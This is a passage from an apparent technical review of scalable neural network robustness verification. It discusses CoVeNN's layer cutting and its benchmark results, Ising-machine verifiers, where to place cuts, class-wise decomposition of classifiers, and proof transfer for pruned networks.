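| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 17 | 18 |
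| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | | 11 | 14 | 45 | 59 | 95 |

With NeuralSAT, CoVeNN proved 95 of the 140 properties, compared with 14 for NeuralSAT alone, which is the "nearly 7 times" in the paper's abstract. Without refinement, it proved 45, or 3.2 times as many as NeuralSAT alone, although the paper's figure is nearly four.

The factor of seven depends heavily on the choice of networks and the GPU's memory. Duong and colleagues deliberately looked for problems that existing tools couldn't handle. On the ResNet with six blocks, which fits in memory without being cut, CoVeNN proved exactly as many properties as the verifier it called. With more GPU memory, the standalone verifiers might prove some of the properties they missed. The experiment shows that cutting can make a large problem fit on a given machine, but it doesn't show that CoVeNN's bounds are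 tighter.

Refinement helped most on the VAEs, where it raised the number of proofs from 3 to 20 on the base network and from 0 to 19 on the wide one. VAEs also have an obvious dividing point at the short code in the middle. In the base network, this code has one channel, while most of the layers around it have eight.

On the ResNets with 12 and 36 blocks, refinement proved no additional properties. The two cuts in the 36-block network lost information, but CoVeNN still proved 13 properties from the first set of boxes. Those properties probably hold by a wide margin. The remaining seven were still unproved after four rounds of refinement or an hour of computing.

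CoVeNN proved the most properties, 95, with P = 128 guesses per round. With P = 64, it proved only 83 because it tightened too few neurons. With P = 256, it proved 91 or 92 because the extra proofs took so long that it often ran out of time. Changing F from 1/3 to 1/2 changed the total by only one.

The underlying verifier also affects the results. α,β-CROWN did much worse than NeuralSAT on two of the VAEs. Duong and colleagues suspect this is because several of its optimizations don't support transposed convolutions, the layers that enlarge the image again. They also didn't tune α,β-CROWN for these networks.

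These results are of little use for comparing CoVeNN with BBPoly. The 36-block ResNet and BBPoly's ResNet34 each have roughly a million neurons, but the weights and properties differ, and nobody appears to have run both tools on the same problems.

### A box in front of an Ising machine

CoVeNN cuts a network to save GPU memory. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Wenxin Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar cut for Ising machines, which are much scarcer than GPUs. An Ising machine searches for the lowest-energy setting of many two-state variables, called spins. A verifier can use the spins to represent which ReLU neurons are active, and the energy to represent the margin by which the correct class wins.

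Current Ising machines have too few spins for a deep network. The proposed scheme therefore uses an ordinary computer to compute a box that contains the outputs of the first part of the network. The Ising machine then looks for the smallest margin of the second part over that box.

The number of spins saved depends on where the network is cut. One of the paper's MNIST classifiers has hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLU neurons, and each neuron needs one spin to record whether it is active. With a cut after the first hidden layer, 32 of these 96 spins would remain. If the machine also has to represent the neurons' values, the cut saves more spins, because each value takes several. Even a tiny classifier for the Iris flower data needed between 198 and 338 spins on average when the machine was given the whole ReLU problem at once.

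The paper's formulation is exact for a whole ReLU network, but with the box it is exact only for the second part. In the example network, an exact solver that starts from DeepPoly's ranges at x7 and x8 would return a maximum of 6 for x11. This is the true maximum over that box, but x11 never exceeds 5 in the full network. A positive margin therefore still proves robustness, but a negative one may come from a point in the box that no input reaches.

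Wenxin Li and colleagues also split the problem in a way that keeps it exact. In their Benders method, one solver chooses which neurons are active and a second checks whether any permitted input produces that pattern. If none does, the second solver returns a constraint that rules out the pattern and others that fail for the same reason. The second solver still works with the whole network, so no link between neurons is lost. In tests on small ReLU networks, the method agreed with an exact solver every time. The experiments don't include the layerwise cut, so the number of proofs that fail because of the box is unknown.

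A physical Ising machine also has limited precision and may stop before it reaches the true minimum. It could then report a positive margin even though a counterexample exists, so its result would not be a proof. Wenxin Li and colleagues therefore claim exactness only when a solver finds the global optimum of their formulation. The hardware isn't yet faster, either. On the Iris problems, the Ising machine took about 1.8 to 12 milliseconds, compared with about 0.3 to 1.2 for an ordinary solver.

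### Where to cut

The best place to cut depends on the property. In the example network, a cut at x5 and x6 makes the first part trivial, because the ranges of 0 to 2 are already exact. The second part takes more work. Ordinary linear bounds on it give x11 ≤ 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2 ≤ 6. Splitting on the sign of x8 solves the problem:

- If x8 ≥ 0, then x11 = 2·x5 + 1 ≤ 5.
- If x8 ≤ 0, then x11 = x5 + x6 + 1 ≤ 5.

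Cutting at x7 and x8 instead puts the hard work in the first part. Either cut can be used to prove x11 ≤ 5.7, but only the later one can be used to prove x7 < 2.5, because the box at x5 and x6 allows x7 to reach 4. CoVeNN tends to cut late, which would be the right choice here.

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) ask a different question in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, which is whether a trained classifier can be split into smaller networks without changing its behaviour. They make one component for each class, rather than for each run of layers, by removing neurons from a copy of the original network. They then pick the class whose component gives the highest score.

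A decomposition counts as successful if it meets three conditions. Its predictions may differ from the original network's on at most 10% of the inputs closest to a decision boundary, where the class changes. Any two components may share at most half of their combined neurons. Each component must be at least 30% smaller than the original network. Lee and colleagues estimate how often the predictions differ near a boundary by using the 20% of samples on which the network's top two classes are closest.

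Only one of the four combinations of network and task met all three conditions. BERT-small, a small language model, did so when sorting texts into the 14 categories of DBPedia-14, with 5.2% disagreement. On AG News, which has four categories, the same model failed with 21% disagreement. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, also failed on CIFAR-10. Their components stayed close to the original predictions only when they used nearly the same neurons as one another.

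Lee and colleagues conclude that language models store information about each class more separately than image models do, but one success in two language tasks is weak evidence for this general claim. Still, the results suggest that dividing an image classifier by class won't easily produce small, independent verification problems.

The paper's introduction also says that successful decompositions make verification scale better, but its experiments don't measure this, and the discussion leaves it for future work. Even the successful case wouldn't be enough to prove the original network robust, because a decomposed model that disagrees with the original on 5% of sampled inputs near the boundary could be robust around an image where the original isn't.

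To transfer a proof from a changed network to the original, a verifier needs a limit on how much their outputs differ over the whole input region. Wenxin Li and colleagues give a condition for pruned networks under which the original is robust too: no output differs by more than τ anywhere in the region, and the pruned network always scores the correct class more than 2τ above every other class. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the correct class's output is τ lower in the original and a competitor's is τ higher. With τ = 0.3, the pruned network needs a margin above 0.6.

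A cut between layers needs no such allowance, because running the two parts in order computes the same function as the original network. The only approximation is the set of values used at the cut, and a verifier can prove that this set contains every output of the first part.
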